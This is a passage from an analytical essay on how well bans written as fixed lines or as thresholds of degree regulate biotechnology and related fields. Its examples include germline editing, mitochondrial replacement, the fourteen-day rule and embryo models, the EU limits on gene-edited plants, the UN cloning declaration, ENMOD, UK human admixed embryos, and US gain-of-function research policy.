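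The drafters wrote "aim" for a good reason. Radiotherapy and chemotherapy can alter the DNA in a patient's eggs or sperm, and they did not want a treaty on genetics to forbid cancer treatment. The wording allows changes that a doctor foresees but does not seek. Scott and Wilkinson (2017), in *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, asked whether it also allows a doctor to alter an embryo to prevent disease in the child, knowing that later generations will benefit. The benefit to later generations could be a secondary aim or a foreseen effect.

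Scott later developed the more permissive reading. On this reading, a doctor who edits an embryo aims to change that embryo's genome, and any change in the children of the person it becomes is an effect, not the aim. In 2022 a Council of Europe committee clarified the words "preventive" and "therapeutic". It said that preventing a disease means avoiding its occurrence, but it did not mention heritable editing. Scott concluded that one could argue that editing an embryo to avoid a serious genetic condition is compatible with the treaty.

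This reading is clever, but under it the clause would forbid only edits made for the sake of grandchildren, which hardly anyone proposes. The embryo is also its parents' descendant, so a court could hold that changing its genome is exactly what Article 13 forbids. However, the official explanatory report describes the "ultimate fear" as the production of people with chosen characteristics, which gives some support to the view that the drafters were not worried about repairing disease genes. A ban that did not mention aims would avoid the dispute, but it would need an express exception for cancer treatment.

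Even "inheritable" has borderline cases. An edit may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others (mosaicism). *Beyond the traditional distinctions of genome editing* points out that some so-called germline interventions could therefore miss the cells that make eggs and sperm, so no descendant would inherit the change. A drafter can deal with this by forbidding any edit to an embryo that someone intends to implant, whether or not the change is inheritable.

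### Mitochondrial replacement in the United Kingdom

The meanings of "modification" and "genome" became a practical question when British scientists developed a way to prevent mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, separate from the DNA in the cell's nucleus. Children inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, so a woman with faulty mitochondria can pass on a serious and sometimes fatal disease.

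Doctors can replace the mitochondria in two ways. In maternal spindle transfer, they move the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor egg whose own chromosomes they have removed, then fertilise that egg. In pronuclear transfer, they fertilise the mother's egg first, then move the nuclear material from the egg and sperm, before it fuses, into a donated embryo whose own nuclear material they have removed. Either way, the child gets nuclear DNA from two parents and mitochondrial DNA from a donor, and a girl can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

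British law allows a clinic to implant only a "permitted" embryo, and the definition excluded modified embryos. In 2008 Parliament created a power to make exceptions, and in 2015 it used that power to allow these techniques. Scott and Wilkinson describe this as the first time any country had removed such a prohibition. During the debate, one MP asked whether Britain wanted to become a rogue state in bioethics.

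The government replied that mitochondrial replacement is germline modification but not genetic modification, because the techniques leave the nuclear genome alone and replace one naturally occurring mitochondrial genome with another without rewriting either. In 2016, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine classified the same techniques as genetic modification, and also as germline modification if the child is a girl, since a boy will not pass on the donor's mitochondria. Two competent bodies therefore agreed on every relevant fact but disagreed about whether the techniques were genetic modification, which makes the term vague by the definition used earlier.

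People defended the British classification mostly with reasons of degree. They said that replacing mitochondria is unlikely to change a child's identity significantly, adds nothing artificial to the gene pool and offers little scope for enhancement. Scott and Wilkinson found no categorical difference between mitochondrial and nuclear changes in their effect on identity, and concluded that whether either is permissible depends on the "context, extent and nature" of the intervention. But they thought more caution about nuclear editing might be justified because it has more uses outside medicine.

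The episode also shows a fixed line working as its supporters hope. Parliament had to debate the exception and vote on it. The regulations name particular techniques, limit them to cases with a risk of serious mitochondrial disease, and require that the nuclear and mitochondrial DNA remain otherwise unaltered. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. British law has so far not been extended to allow nuclear editing, though ten years is a short time to judge whether one exception will lead to others.

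### The law on inheritable editing today

No country has openly authorised anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against it. Only 19 of the countries prohibited editing embryos for laboratory research, and 11 allowed it.

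Chinese prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence, an offence that has nothing to do with genetics. Because of his case, China amended its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting edited embryos in people or animals. Prosecutors will now have to prove that somebody edited an embryo and implanted it, without having to argue about how much the edit changed. The United Kingdom also draws a clear line, because its definition of a permitted embryo excludes any embryo whose nuclear DNA has been altered. The United States has used a budget provision, which Congress must renew every year, to stop its drug regulator from considering proposals involving edited embryos.

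Professional opinion has softened more than the statutes have. According to Zou and colleagues, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in 2021, and South Africa's health department issued guidelines in May 2024 that were more encouraging in tone than other countries' had been. In 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, and in 2026 Knoepfler also called for a temporary halt. In Evans's terms, a moratorium that lasts until editing is safe is a speed bump, while a ten-year moratorium acts as a barrier until it expires and its supporters have to win the argument again.

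Calls for a moratorium don't all draw the same line either. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* compared dozens of statements and found that some would prohibit any editing of embryos, eggs or sperm that modifies the human genome, while others refer only to nuclear genome editing. The narrower wording leaves out mitochondria, so anyone who signs one of these statements takes a position on the British dispute, perhaps without noticing.

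### Why the limit on embryo research is fourteen days

In many countries, the law on embryo research draws a fixed line at fourteen days after fertilisation, and scientists may not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond that point. An American advisory board proposed this limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock made it famous in 1984.

Warnock's committee had biological reasons for choosing a point near day fourteen. At about that time a faint band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the head and tail of the body will be. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so the streak is arguably the first sign of a single individual. The nervous system has also not begun to form by then. Yet the committee accepted that development is continuous and that biology alone could not determine when research should stop. It wanted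 a precise limit anyway, because the public needed reassurance and scientists needed to know what was allowed.

The British statute of 1990 forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days. An inspector can therefore count days without looking for the streak. The statute also has to define when the count starts and exclude any time the embryo spends frozen.

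This line held for decades, but for most of that time nobody could cross it, because embryos in the laboratory usually died within about nine days. Teams in Cambridge and New York first kept some alive for twelve or thirteen days in 2016, and they ended the experiments because of the rule. The earlier record is weak evidence that fixed lines hold under pressure. The two teams' decision to stop is better evidence, because they gave up results they could probably have had within days.

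Pressure to move the limit began almost at once. In 2021 the stem cell society, which had endorsed the limit in its 2016 guidelines, recommended public discussion of research beyond fourteen days. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a twenty-eight-day limit in 2023, and the British fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. Supporters say that scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when many pregnancies fail, and that after day twenty-eight scientists can learn more from tissue donated after terminations.

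Opponents of a later limit argue that people who get used to research on very early embryos will accept research on later ones, then on fetuses, and eventually on newborn babies. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* sets out this slippery slope argument and adds that philosophers have widely criticised its prediction for lack of evidence. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* replies that the possibility of moving a limit does not by itself show that there is a slope, let alone a slippery one. This is right, and the reason for choosing day twenty-eight supports it. That reason is the lack of other tissue to study before then, and it no longer applies once other tissue is available, so it gives nobody a reason to extend the limit to day forty.

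A limit that gets much of its value from looking permanent still loses some of that value the first time regulators revise it, even for a good reason. Politicians had offered the fourteen-day rule to the public as the safeguard against a slippery slope, and *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* warns that changing it might weaken confidence that regulators can hold a boundary.

### Embryo models

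A limit counted in days from fertilisation works only for embryos made by fertilisation. Scientists can now get human stem cells to assemble into structures that resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models that had grown for about eight days and looked much like a fourteen-day embryo. The fourteen-day limit is precise, but nobody can apply it to these models without first deciding when to start counting and whether a model is an embryo at all.

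Australia has had to decide the second of these questions. In 2021 a team led by Jose Polo at Monash University reprogrammed adult skin cells, which then formed hollow balls resembling blastocysts, the form embryos take about five days after fertilisation. The team called them iBlastoids. Australian law requires a licence for research on human embryos. Besides fertilised eggs, its definition of an embryo covers the product of any other process that starts the organised development of an entity with a human genome, if the entity has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The national licensing committee decided that iBlastoids met this definition.

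Legislators had written the broad definition with cloning in mind, and it worked as they intended when it covered a technique they had not foreseen. But the definition depends on the word "potential". An iBlastoid is a borderline case that scientists could settle by growing one to see whether it reaches the primitive streak, but the law restricts that test. If it can reach the streak, it was an embryo from the start, and the scientist needed a licence to do the experiment.

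Other definitions give different answers. The British statute defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which doesn't help with embryo models, since everyone agrees they are human but not whether they are embryos. In 2024, British scientists and lawyers published a voluntary code for embryo models that lets an oversight committee decide how long each project may run. The International Society for Stem Cell Research added two categorical lines in 2025, that nobody should put a model into a womb and that nobody should try to grow one in the laboratory until it could survive. Both are easy to apply, but they leave a long stretch of development between them in which the natural question is how closely a model resembles an embryo. Resemblance comes in degrees, as American courts have found in drug cases.

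### Twenty changes to a plant

The imaginary law that permits twenty genetic changes has a real counterpart in farming. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which sorts gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are exempt from almost all the rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), while category 2 plants still need authorisation. The number of changes is therefore a threshold for a licensing scheme, and a breeder who exceeds it may still get permission to sell the plant. According to Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026), the law came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it does not apply for another two years. The European Commission must adopt the detailed implementing rules by 17 July 2028.

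The law's purpose is to exempt plants that could also occur naturally or result from conventional breeding. A plant is equivalent to a conventional one if it has no more than twenty modifications "per monoploid genome", meaning for each copy of the basic set of chromosomes. Many plants have two copies, and some have more. With *p* copies, the limit for the whole plant is

$$L = 20p.$$

This gives limits of 40 for soya (which has two copies), 80 for potatoes and 120 for bread wheat. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of the law, lists these figures but also gives 80 for maize, which should be 40 because breeders normally treat maize as having two copies. Readers can evidently disagree about the limit even when the law contains a number.

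Defining one modification took the drafters most of a page:

- Replacing or inserting up to twenty letters of DNA counts as one change. A longer insertion of new sequence disqualifies the plant.
- Deleting any number of letters also counts as one.
- A protein-coding sequence may contain at most three changes of these types, but regulatory sequences have no such limit.
- Inserting a continuous stretch of DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing counts as one change, whatever its length, if it meets certain conditions about interrupting the plant's own genes.
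- Changes that the developer made along the way and then removed do not count.

Forty insertions of twenty DNA letters each would add only 800 letters to a soya plant's genome. A single deletion could remove whole genes and still count as just one of the forty changes allowed. So the number measures how many separate alterations a plant has, not how much they change it.

Herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide disqualifies a plant, regardless of the number of edits, if the developer intended the trait. The drafters added this categorical rule because these traits worried them, and they decided that what such a plant does matters more than how many edits produced it.

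Officials can apply these criteria quickly. The developer has to show that the plant qualifies, and the authority normally has thirty working days to check. The European Union describes this check as technical, with no assessment of risk. This is an improvement over asking whether a plant is "substantially" different from its ancestors.

Under the law, if a developer edits an exempt plant again, the plant must be rechecked against all the criteria. But if somebody crosses two exempt plants by ordinary breeding, the offspring stay exempt without a check. If each parent has reached the limit and they have no edits in common, a breeder could combine all their edits over several generations in a single plant with twice the limit. Four such founders could give four times the limit. The drafters presumably accepted this because they regard the parents as equivalent to conventional plants, which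 breeders may cross freely. The case is similar to that of the couple with fifteen edits each, and here too the legislature chose to regulate laboratory work but not reproduction.

Critics have attacked the number from opposite directions. In *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, Robinson and Antoniou (2026) argue that the counting criteria alone are not enough to show that a plant could have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. Robinson works for a group that campaigns against GM crops, and Antoniou is a molecular geneticist. A French food safety agency had already questioned the scientific basis of the criteria in 2023. One reason for doubt is that each of twenty changes might occur in nature, but the chance of all twenty occurring in one plant is negligible.

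The European Food Safety Authority answered the French agency in 2024. It found that natural mutation and older methods using radiation or chemicals also produce plants with these types and numbers of changes, and it considered the equivalence justified. This is a good answer to the charge that twenty is unnaturally high, but it does not explain why the limit is twenty rather than thirty, since older methods often produce many more changes than either.

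Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) argues that the categories are a poor proxy for risk and that regulators should treat all engineered crops like conventional ones. If that is right, a plant with one edit over the limit has to go through years of authorisation for no benefit. The two camps disagree about how dangerous edited plants are, but both object that the limit matches the risk poorly, not that it is unclear.

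The limit has proved easy to change. The Commission's 2023 proposal allowed twenty modifications per plant. The final text counts them per genome copy instead, which doubled the limit for soya and multiplied it by six for wheat before any breeder had used it. The Commission can also amend the criteria if it publishes a report showing that science has advanced and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. Changing a number openly is better than letting the meaning of an adjective drift, but the argument that a fixed line prevents a slippery slope supports a limit of zero much better than a limit of twenty.

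### The cloning treaty that failed

Governments can also agree on what an act is and still fail to agree on a ban. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned child. Hardly any government defended such cloning. The technique was also easy to describe, since a laboratory makes a cloned embryo by replacing an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell.

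The negotiators split over how much human cloning to forbid. France, Germany and later Belgium wanted to ban cloned births and leave each country to decide about cloning embryos for research. The United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See, among others, wanted to ban both. They objected to creating human embryos to destroy them, and argued that a ban on births alone would be hard to enforce once laboratories had a supply of cloned embryos. Their opponents did not want to give up research that might lead to new treatments. The draft convention of 2002 had avoided this dispute by forbidding only pregnancies.

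In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question of a treaty on human cloning for two years. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides still could not agree. In March 2005 it gave up on a treaty and adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life. A government that allows research cloning can argue that such research is compatible with dignity. The declaration is not binding, and countries such as the United Kingdom continued the research.

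Diver's account of vague wording predicts this result. Both of the precise texts available made it obvious who would lose, and the vague phrase attracted more votes because it did not make this clear. A fixed line is clear to the people who have to obey it, but that clarity can make it harder to enact than a ban whose supporters each read it differently. Governments still lost something when they failed to agree on either precise text, since nearly all of them wanted to forbid cloned births.

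### Where the vagueness goes

A fixed line removes the question of how large a change has to be before the law forbids it. But there are still borderline cases about what belongs to the category, such as whether replacing mitochondria is genetic modification or whether an iBlastoid is an embryo.

Doubts about what a fixed line covers cause fewer problems than doubts about what counts as "fundamental", partly because they are much rarer. A ban on inheritable modification clearly covers an ordinary edit to an embryo's nuclear DNA followed by a pregnancy. Under a threshold of degree, the doubtful cases include much of the work that researchers would most like to do. Doubts about a definition also tend to concern a whole technique. Parliament could settle the status of mitochondrial replacement for every clinic with one set of regulations, whereas a ruling that one edit is not fundamental would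 give the next laboratory little guidance on a different edit.

But new techniques keep producing these doubts, so someone has to maintain the definitions. Scientists also have a reason to work just outside a category that the law restricts, as they do when they study embryo models because they aren't allowed to use embryos. When the existing definition doesn't settle a new case, as often happens, a legislature or committee has to return to the purpose of the line and ask how much a technique affects identity, or how closely a structure resembles an embryo. These are still judgements of degree, but only a few people have to make them, and they can do so before anyone risks prison.

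Better definitions would not fix the bad fit. If editing became safe tomorrow, a ban on inheritable changes would still clearly forbid a couple who both have sickle cell anaemia from using it. The ban would apply because the change is inheritable, regardless of the size of the edit or any harm to their child, and they would have to wait for a legislature to make an exception.

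## Do bans written in degrees work in practice?

A threshold of degree could spare that couple, since repairing one gene is a small change by almost anyone's standard. But somebody would have to apply it, and the arguments for and against vague laws don't settle how well officials do that. Governments have put thresholds of degree into at least three sets of rules on research and technology. A 1977 treaty restricts changing the environment as a weapon, a British law regulates embryos that mix human and animal DNA, and American policy restricts research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

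### Weather as a weapon

During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to make rain fall on North Vietnamese supply routes. The Soviet Union raised environmental warfare at the United Nations in 1974. Several delegations cited the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment as a reason to act, according to *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), a law journal article on the resulting treaty. The Environmental Modification Convention, usually called ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977 and came into force the next year.

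Article I, as published by the United Nations, forbids a state from harming another party to the treaty by manipulating the environment for hostile purposes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". A factsheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) lists three conditions that must all hold: the purpose must be hostile, the victim must be another party, and the effects must be large enough. The treaty covers only techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes.

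Negotiators agreed on what the three adjectives mean in 1976, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts:

- "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or roughly a season.
- "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

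*Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that these definitions belong to the negotiating record, not the treaty itself. When Argentina joined in 1987, it declared that it would interpret the words as the negotiators had defined them, and the United Nations printed the definitions beside the declaration.

The first two definitions come close to numerical thresholds, although "several hundred" and "roughly a season" still have borderline cases. The third defines "severe" using other vague words. Because the treaty joins the three with "or", an attack that is too small to be widespread and too short to be long-lasting is still illegal if it is severe. Whether a small, brief attack is lawful therefore depends on the vague third definition.

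Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, uses nearly the same words as ENMOD but joins them with "and". Article 35(3) prohibits methods of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". Some of the Protocol's negotiators took "long-term" to mean at least twenty or thirty years. The ENMOD negotiators had said that their definitions applied only to ENMOD, so a lawyer cannot simply apply them to the Protocol.

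The table applies both tests to four imaginary attacks on a state that belongs to both treaties. In each, the attacker deliberately manipulates a natural process.

| Effects of the attack | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| 500 square kilometres flooded for two weeks, with minor damage | Covered, as widespread | Not covered |
| 50 square kilometres flooded for a week, with thousands of deaths | Covered, as severe | Not covered |
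| 500 square kilometres of farmland ruined for thirty years | Covered | Probably covered |
| 50 square kilometres flooded for two weeks, with minor damage | Not covered by the definitions | Not covered |

The Protocol is broader in another respect, because it covers damage from ordinary bombs and shells as well as from manipulated weather, including damage that an attacker expects but does not intend.

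Critics of ENMOD object to the last row. A treaty that forbids only large environmental attacks might seem to legitimize small ones, and a state could repeat the small flood somewhere else the next month. The definitions include no rule for adding such attacks together. UNODA records efforts to clarify or remove the restrictive words, but those words are still in the treaty.

The negotiators reduced this problem elsewhere in the record. They listed phenomena that environmental modification could cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in clouds and rainfall, and agreed that hostile use of techniques to produce them would have, or could reasonably be expected to have, effects of the forbidden size. On a literal reading, a state that deliberately causes one of these phenomena to harm another party can't defend itself by saying that it was small. The threshold of degree would then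 matter little except for phenomena that nobody had listed. This reading is attractive, but it relies on a document outside the treaty and fits poorly with the decision to define "widespread" in square kilometres.

ENMOD has no court. According to the *ENMOD Fact Sheet* (2016), a party with a complaint can consult the other state and ask for a Consultative Committee of Experts, set up under the treaty's annex. The committee can make findings of fact but doesn't vote on matters of substance. The party can also complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. No state appears to have used either procedure.

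The best-known possible ground for a complaint under ENMOD is Iraq's burning of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991. Soon afterwards, diplomats, scientists and students met to discuss the treaty's threshold, and Peace Magazine's *How Much is Too Much?* reported that nobody had yet applied the treaty rigorously but that it could forbid bombing oil wells in the Gulf. The smoke and oil probably met at least one of the three size tests. But Iraq had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and setting fire to a well is not obviously a manipulation of natural processes. The threshold was therefore the easiest requirement to meet. ENMOD is the weak kind of ban in the dilemma, but critics who say its threshold is too high explain only part of the weakness.

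### Embryos with human and animal DNA

British lawmakers used a degree word more sparingly. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* added a section on "human admixed embryos" to the 1990 Act, and in the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* the definition has five parts:

1. An embryo made by putting human genetic material into an animal egg or cell in place of its nucleus. Most of these embryos, known as cybrids, are human apart from their mitochondria.
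2. An embryo made from human and animal eggs or sperm, or from their nuclear material.
3. A human embryo into which somebody has introduced "any sequence" of animal DNA.
4. A human embryo altered by adding one or more animal cells.
5. Any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, if the animal DNA "is not predominant".

Parts one to four are categorical. Adding a single animal cell to a human embryo is enough to bring it under one of them, and a 50:50 hybrid made from an egg and a sperm falls under part two, so nobody has to decide which species predominates. The degree word applies only to the remaining cases, mostly animal embryos to which someone has added a lot of human material.

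The Act also bans the procedure that worried people most, without making the ban depend on whether animal DNA predominates. It forbids anyone to place in a woman a human admixed embryo, "any other embryo that is not a human embryo", or animal eggs or sperm. An embryo in which animal DNA predominates is not a human admixed embryo, but the ban still covers it because it is not a human embryo either. A scientist accused of starting such a pregnancy therefore could not use the percentage of animal DNA as a defence.

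Creating, keeping or using an admixed embryo is lawful with a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which also licenses research on ordinary human embryos. Progress Educational Trust's *Aligning research legislation* describes the 2008 reform as bringing the five categories of admixed embryo within the existing licensing regime. A licence cannot authorise keeping an admixed embryo beyond fourteen days or placing one in an animal. A minister can amend the definition of an admixed embryo by regulations if the science changes.

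The Act does not say how to measure predominance. This rarely matters, because a mouse embryo with one human gene is plainly a mouse embryo. But suppose a researcher adds human cells to an animal embryo, and the human cells multiply faster. Animal DNA could predominate on the first day and human DNA on the fifth. The researcher would then be keeping an admixed embryo, which needs a licence, without having set out to create one. Counting the DNA would show whether the embryo was admixed on a given day, but only if everyone agreed that predominance is a matter of quantity. Some might judge it by effect instead, because a small amount of human DNA could affect an animal more than a large amount that does nothing.

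Embryos with predominantly animal DNA fall outside the embryo law. The Home Office regulates experiments on live animals under a separate Act, which protects mammals before birth only in the last third of gestation. An early animal embryo with some human cells can therefore fall outside both Acts. This gap is less worrying because the embryo still can't be put into a woman, but predominance decides whether some research needs any permission under these two Acts.

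The more troubling cases concern animals after birth. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences, which represents leading British medical researchers, advised the government to sort experiments on animals containing human material into three groups. Most would need only the ordinary review for animal research. A national expert body would also review a second group, including experiments that substantially modify an animal's brain in ways that might make its function more "human-like", especially in large animals. The Academy thought a small third group should not be licensed for the time being. This group included transplants of enough human neural cells into a monkey or ape that its brain might change substantially and produce human-like behaviour.

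"Human-like" is a threshold of degree, and it is close to Annas's question of what is fundamental to being human. The Academy chose it because the proportion of human DNA is a poor measure of what worries people. A mouse with many human liver cells troubles few people, but a monkey with far fewer human cells might trouble many if those cells changed how it thought. Counting cells would be clearer but would rank these animals in the wrong order. The Academy therefore wanted experts to judge each proposal before it began, and the phrase "for the time being" left them room to revise the third group.

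There has been little enforcement. The embryo regulator licensed three British teams to make cybrids in 2008, before the new Act passed, but the teams struggled to find funding, and a newer way of making similar stem cells without eggs made the work less attractive. Prosecutors don't appear to have brought any case that depended on the word "predominant". The law has so far avoided both sides of the dilemma, mainly because its drafters made so little of it depend on that word.

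### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

American policy on pathogens relies much more on judgements of degree. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial, but people disagree about work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Two experiments published in 2012 showed that scientists could make a dangerous bird flu transmissible between mammals. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain research on influenza and two kinds of coronavirus while it wrote a policy.

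*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a framework that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in 2017. Funding agencies had to refer a proposal for extra review if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", and also likely to spread uncontrollably and to cause significant illness or death. It was enhanced if it resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens recovered from nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

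That definition contains the word "likely" four times, and an official had to decide whether a result that met all four conditions was "reasonably anticipated". Officials therefore had to make several judgements of probability before the review that was supposed to assess the risk. Because all the conditions had to be met, a plan to make a mild virus more contagious could fall outside the framework.

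The government then changed the wording three times:

| Policy | Words that link the research to the dangerous result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| HHS framework, 2017 | "reasonably anticipated" | Extra review before funding |
| Government-wide policy, 2024 | "reasonably anticipated", now with a definition | Review by the institution and the agency |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "seek or achieve" | An end to funding, or its suspension |
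| Government-wide policy, July 2026 | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | No federal funding |
| The same policy, for "potential" cases | "could potentially result in" | Review before funding |

The first two rows are triggers for review, and the 2025 order turned the threshold into a funding ban. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but one day earlier the White House issued an executive order directing its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline.

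The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity to it, helping it resist treatment, helping it spread and recreating an extinct one. Most have no minimum size, so making an agent slightly more stable would satisfy the wording on increasing stability. The test of size is a separate requirement that the research be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines those as substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, farming or the economy, and gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The example helps more than the definition, which mostly replaces "significant" with "substantial".

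A proposal in the "potential" category goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work meets either definition.
2. If it may, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering paying for it, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that no dangerous research takes place.
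4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within ninety days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund it.

The review is supposed to confirm that the project does not fall under the ban, so formally nobody receives an exception. But some of the research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, and under a footnote, reviewers are asked to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. They could then classify only one of two equally risky projects as dangerous because the other is more useful. That may be sensible policy, but it puts an unstated exception to the ban into the definition of "dangerous".

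The ban withholds money and carries no prison sentence. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and become ineligible for others for up to five years. The policy states that only new legislation could stop privately funded work. But institutions that take federal money must check all their life sciences research against the definitions, whoever funds it. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

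### Judging a result before the experiment

A police officer can measure a car's speed when the driver breaks the limit, but the official who applies the pathogen policy has to predict whether an experiment will produce a dangerous result, and researchers usually do experiments because they don't know the result.

GAO objected in 2023 that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for "reasonably anticipated". Agencies could interpret the phrase differently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* lists a standard for the phrase first among GAO's recommendations. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had still not carried out that recommendation by December 2025.

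The phrase combines scientific uncertainty about how a modified pathogen will behave with vagueness about how probable a result must be before one can "reasonably" anticipate it. More research on viruses could reduce the uncertainty but not the vagueness. The Supreme Court objected to a similar combination in *Johnson*.

The 2024 policy did supply a definition, and the 2026 policy uses the same one to explain when research "has the potential" for a result. Experts in the field would have to expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a result that is technically possible and "highly unlikely" does not count. This is an improvement because it specifies whose expectations matter and sets the threshold somewhere between bare possibility and near-certainty. That range is still wide. Two virologists who agree that the chance is 3 per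 cent can disagree about whether that is trivial, and they will often disagree about the figure too. The 2026 policy also bases the ban itself on "substantial risk" but never defines the term, so reviewers have no guidance on how to tell a substantial risk from a non-trivial one.

A test of likelihood can also ban the less dangerous of two projects and allow the other. One project might have a 30 per cent chance of producing a pathogen that would kill a hundred people, and another a 1 per cent chance of producing one that would kill a million. If both pathogens were certain to escape, the first project would kill 30 people on average and the second 10,000, yet experts might call the second result highly unlikely. The 2026 policy has separate tests for how likely the change is and how bad its consequences could be, but no instruction to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is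 greater. A drafter could fix this by lowering the required likelihood as the harm rises, though the numbers would be rough guesses.

Splitting reappears here in terms of probability. If each of *n* independent experiments has a chance *p* of producing the dangerous result, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of fifty experiments has a 2 per cent chance of producing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. Yet each application would describe something unlikely. This could happen without anyone dividing the work to evade the rule, if fifty laboratories were pursuing their own questions. A reviewer would have to see the whole programme of research, rather than single proposals, to add up the risks.

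The words "seeks" and "achieves" avoid some of this. Whether a researcher seeks a dangerous result depends on the plan, which exists before the experiment, and whether the experiment achieves one depends on the result, which an expert can examine afterwards. But "seeks" misses accidents, and "achieves" applies too late to prevent them. The policy therefore requires researchers to keep evaluating their work, to stop immediately if it may have become dangerous, and to report it within 24 hours. It also includes penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected dangerous result, so a researcher could lose five years of funding over a judgement that seemed reasonable at the time but looks obviously wrong in hindsight.

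A list of pathogens would avoid prediction, and the United States has one for laboratories that possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents. But GAO found that officials feared adding the virus that causes COVID-19 would burden hospitals and testing centres with reports and inspections during the pandemic, and the law let officials waive those duties for only sixty days. The 2026 policy deliberately moved from a list to a judgement of risk. Cobb (2026) wrote in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new test centres on the potential consequences of research, whereas the older rules centred on a limited set of pathogens.

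### Too few reviews, then too many suspensions

Very little research seems to have reached the special review under the 2017 framework. For its 2023 report, GAO examined the two reviewed awards that involved making potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible. It also examined a grant for studying such pathogens without enhancing them, which was not subject to the review. Two awards in about five years could mean that researchers rarely proposed this kind of work, or that agencies read "reasonably anticipated" narrowly and seldom referred it for review.

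The number rose sharply after the 2025 order. In its *Implementation Update*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, first asked scientists to look for dangerous gain-of-function work among their own projects. In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. By July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 of them as tuberculosis research and reported that NIH had flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension in a letter.

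How the list grew matters more than its length. Staff at the NIH institute for infectious diseases had listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them they had been wrong to make that judgement and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The staff had applied a threshold of degree in the ordinary way, by deciding each case. Memoli's order postponed those decisions and paused every project that might meet the definition.

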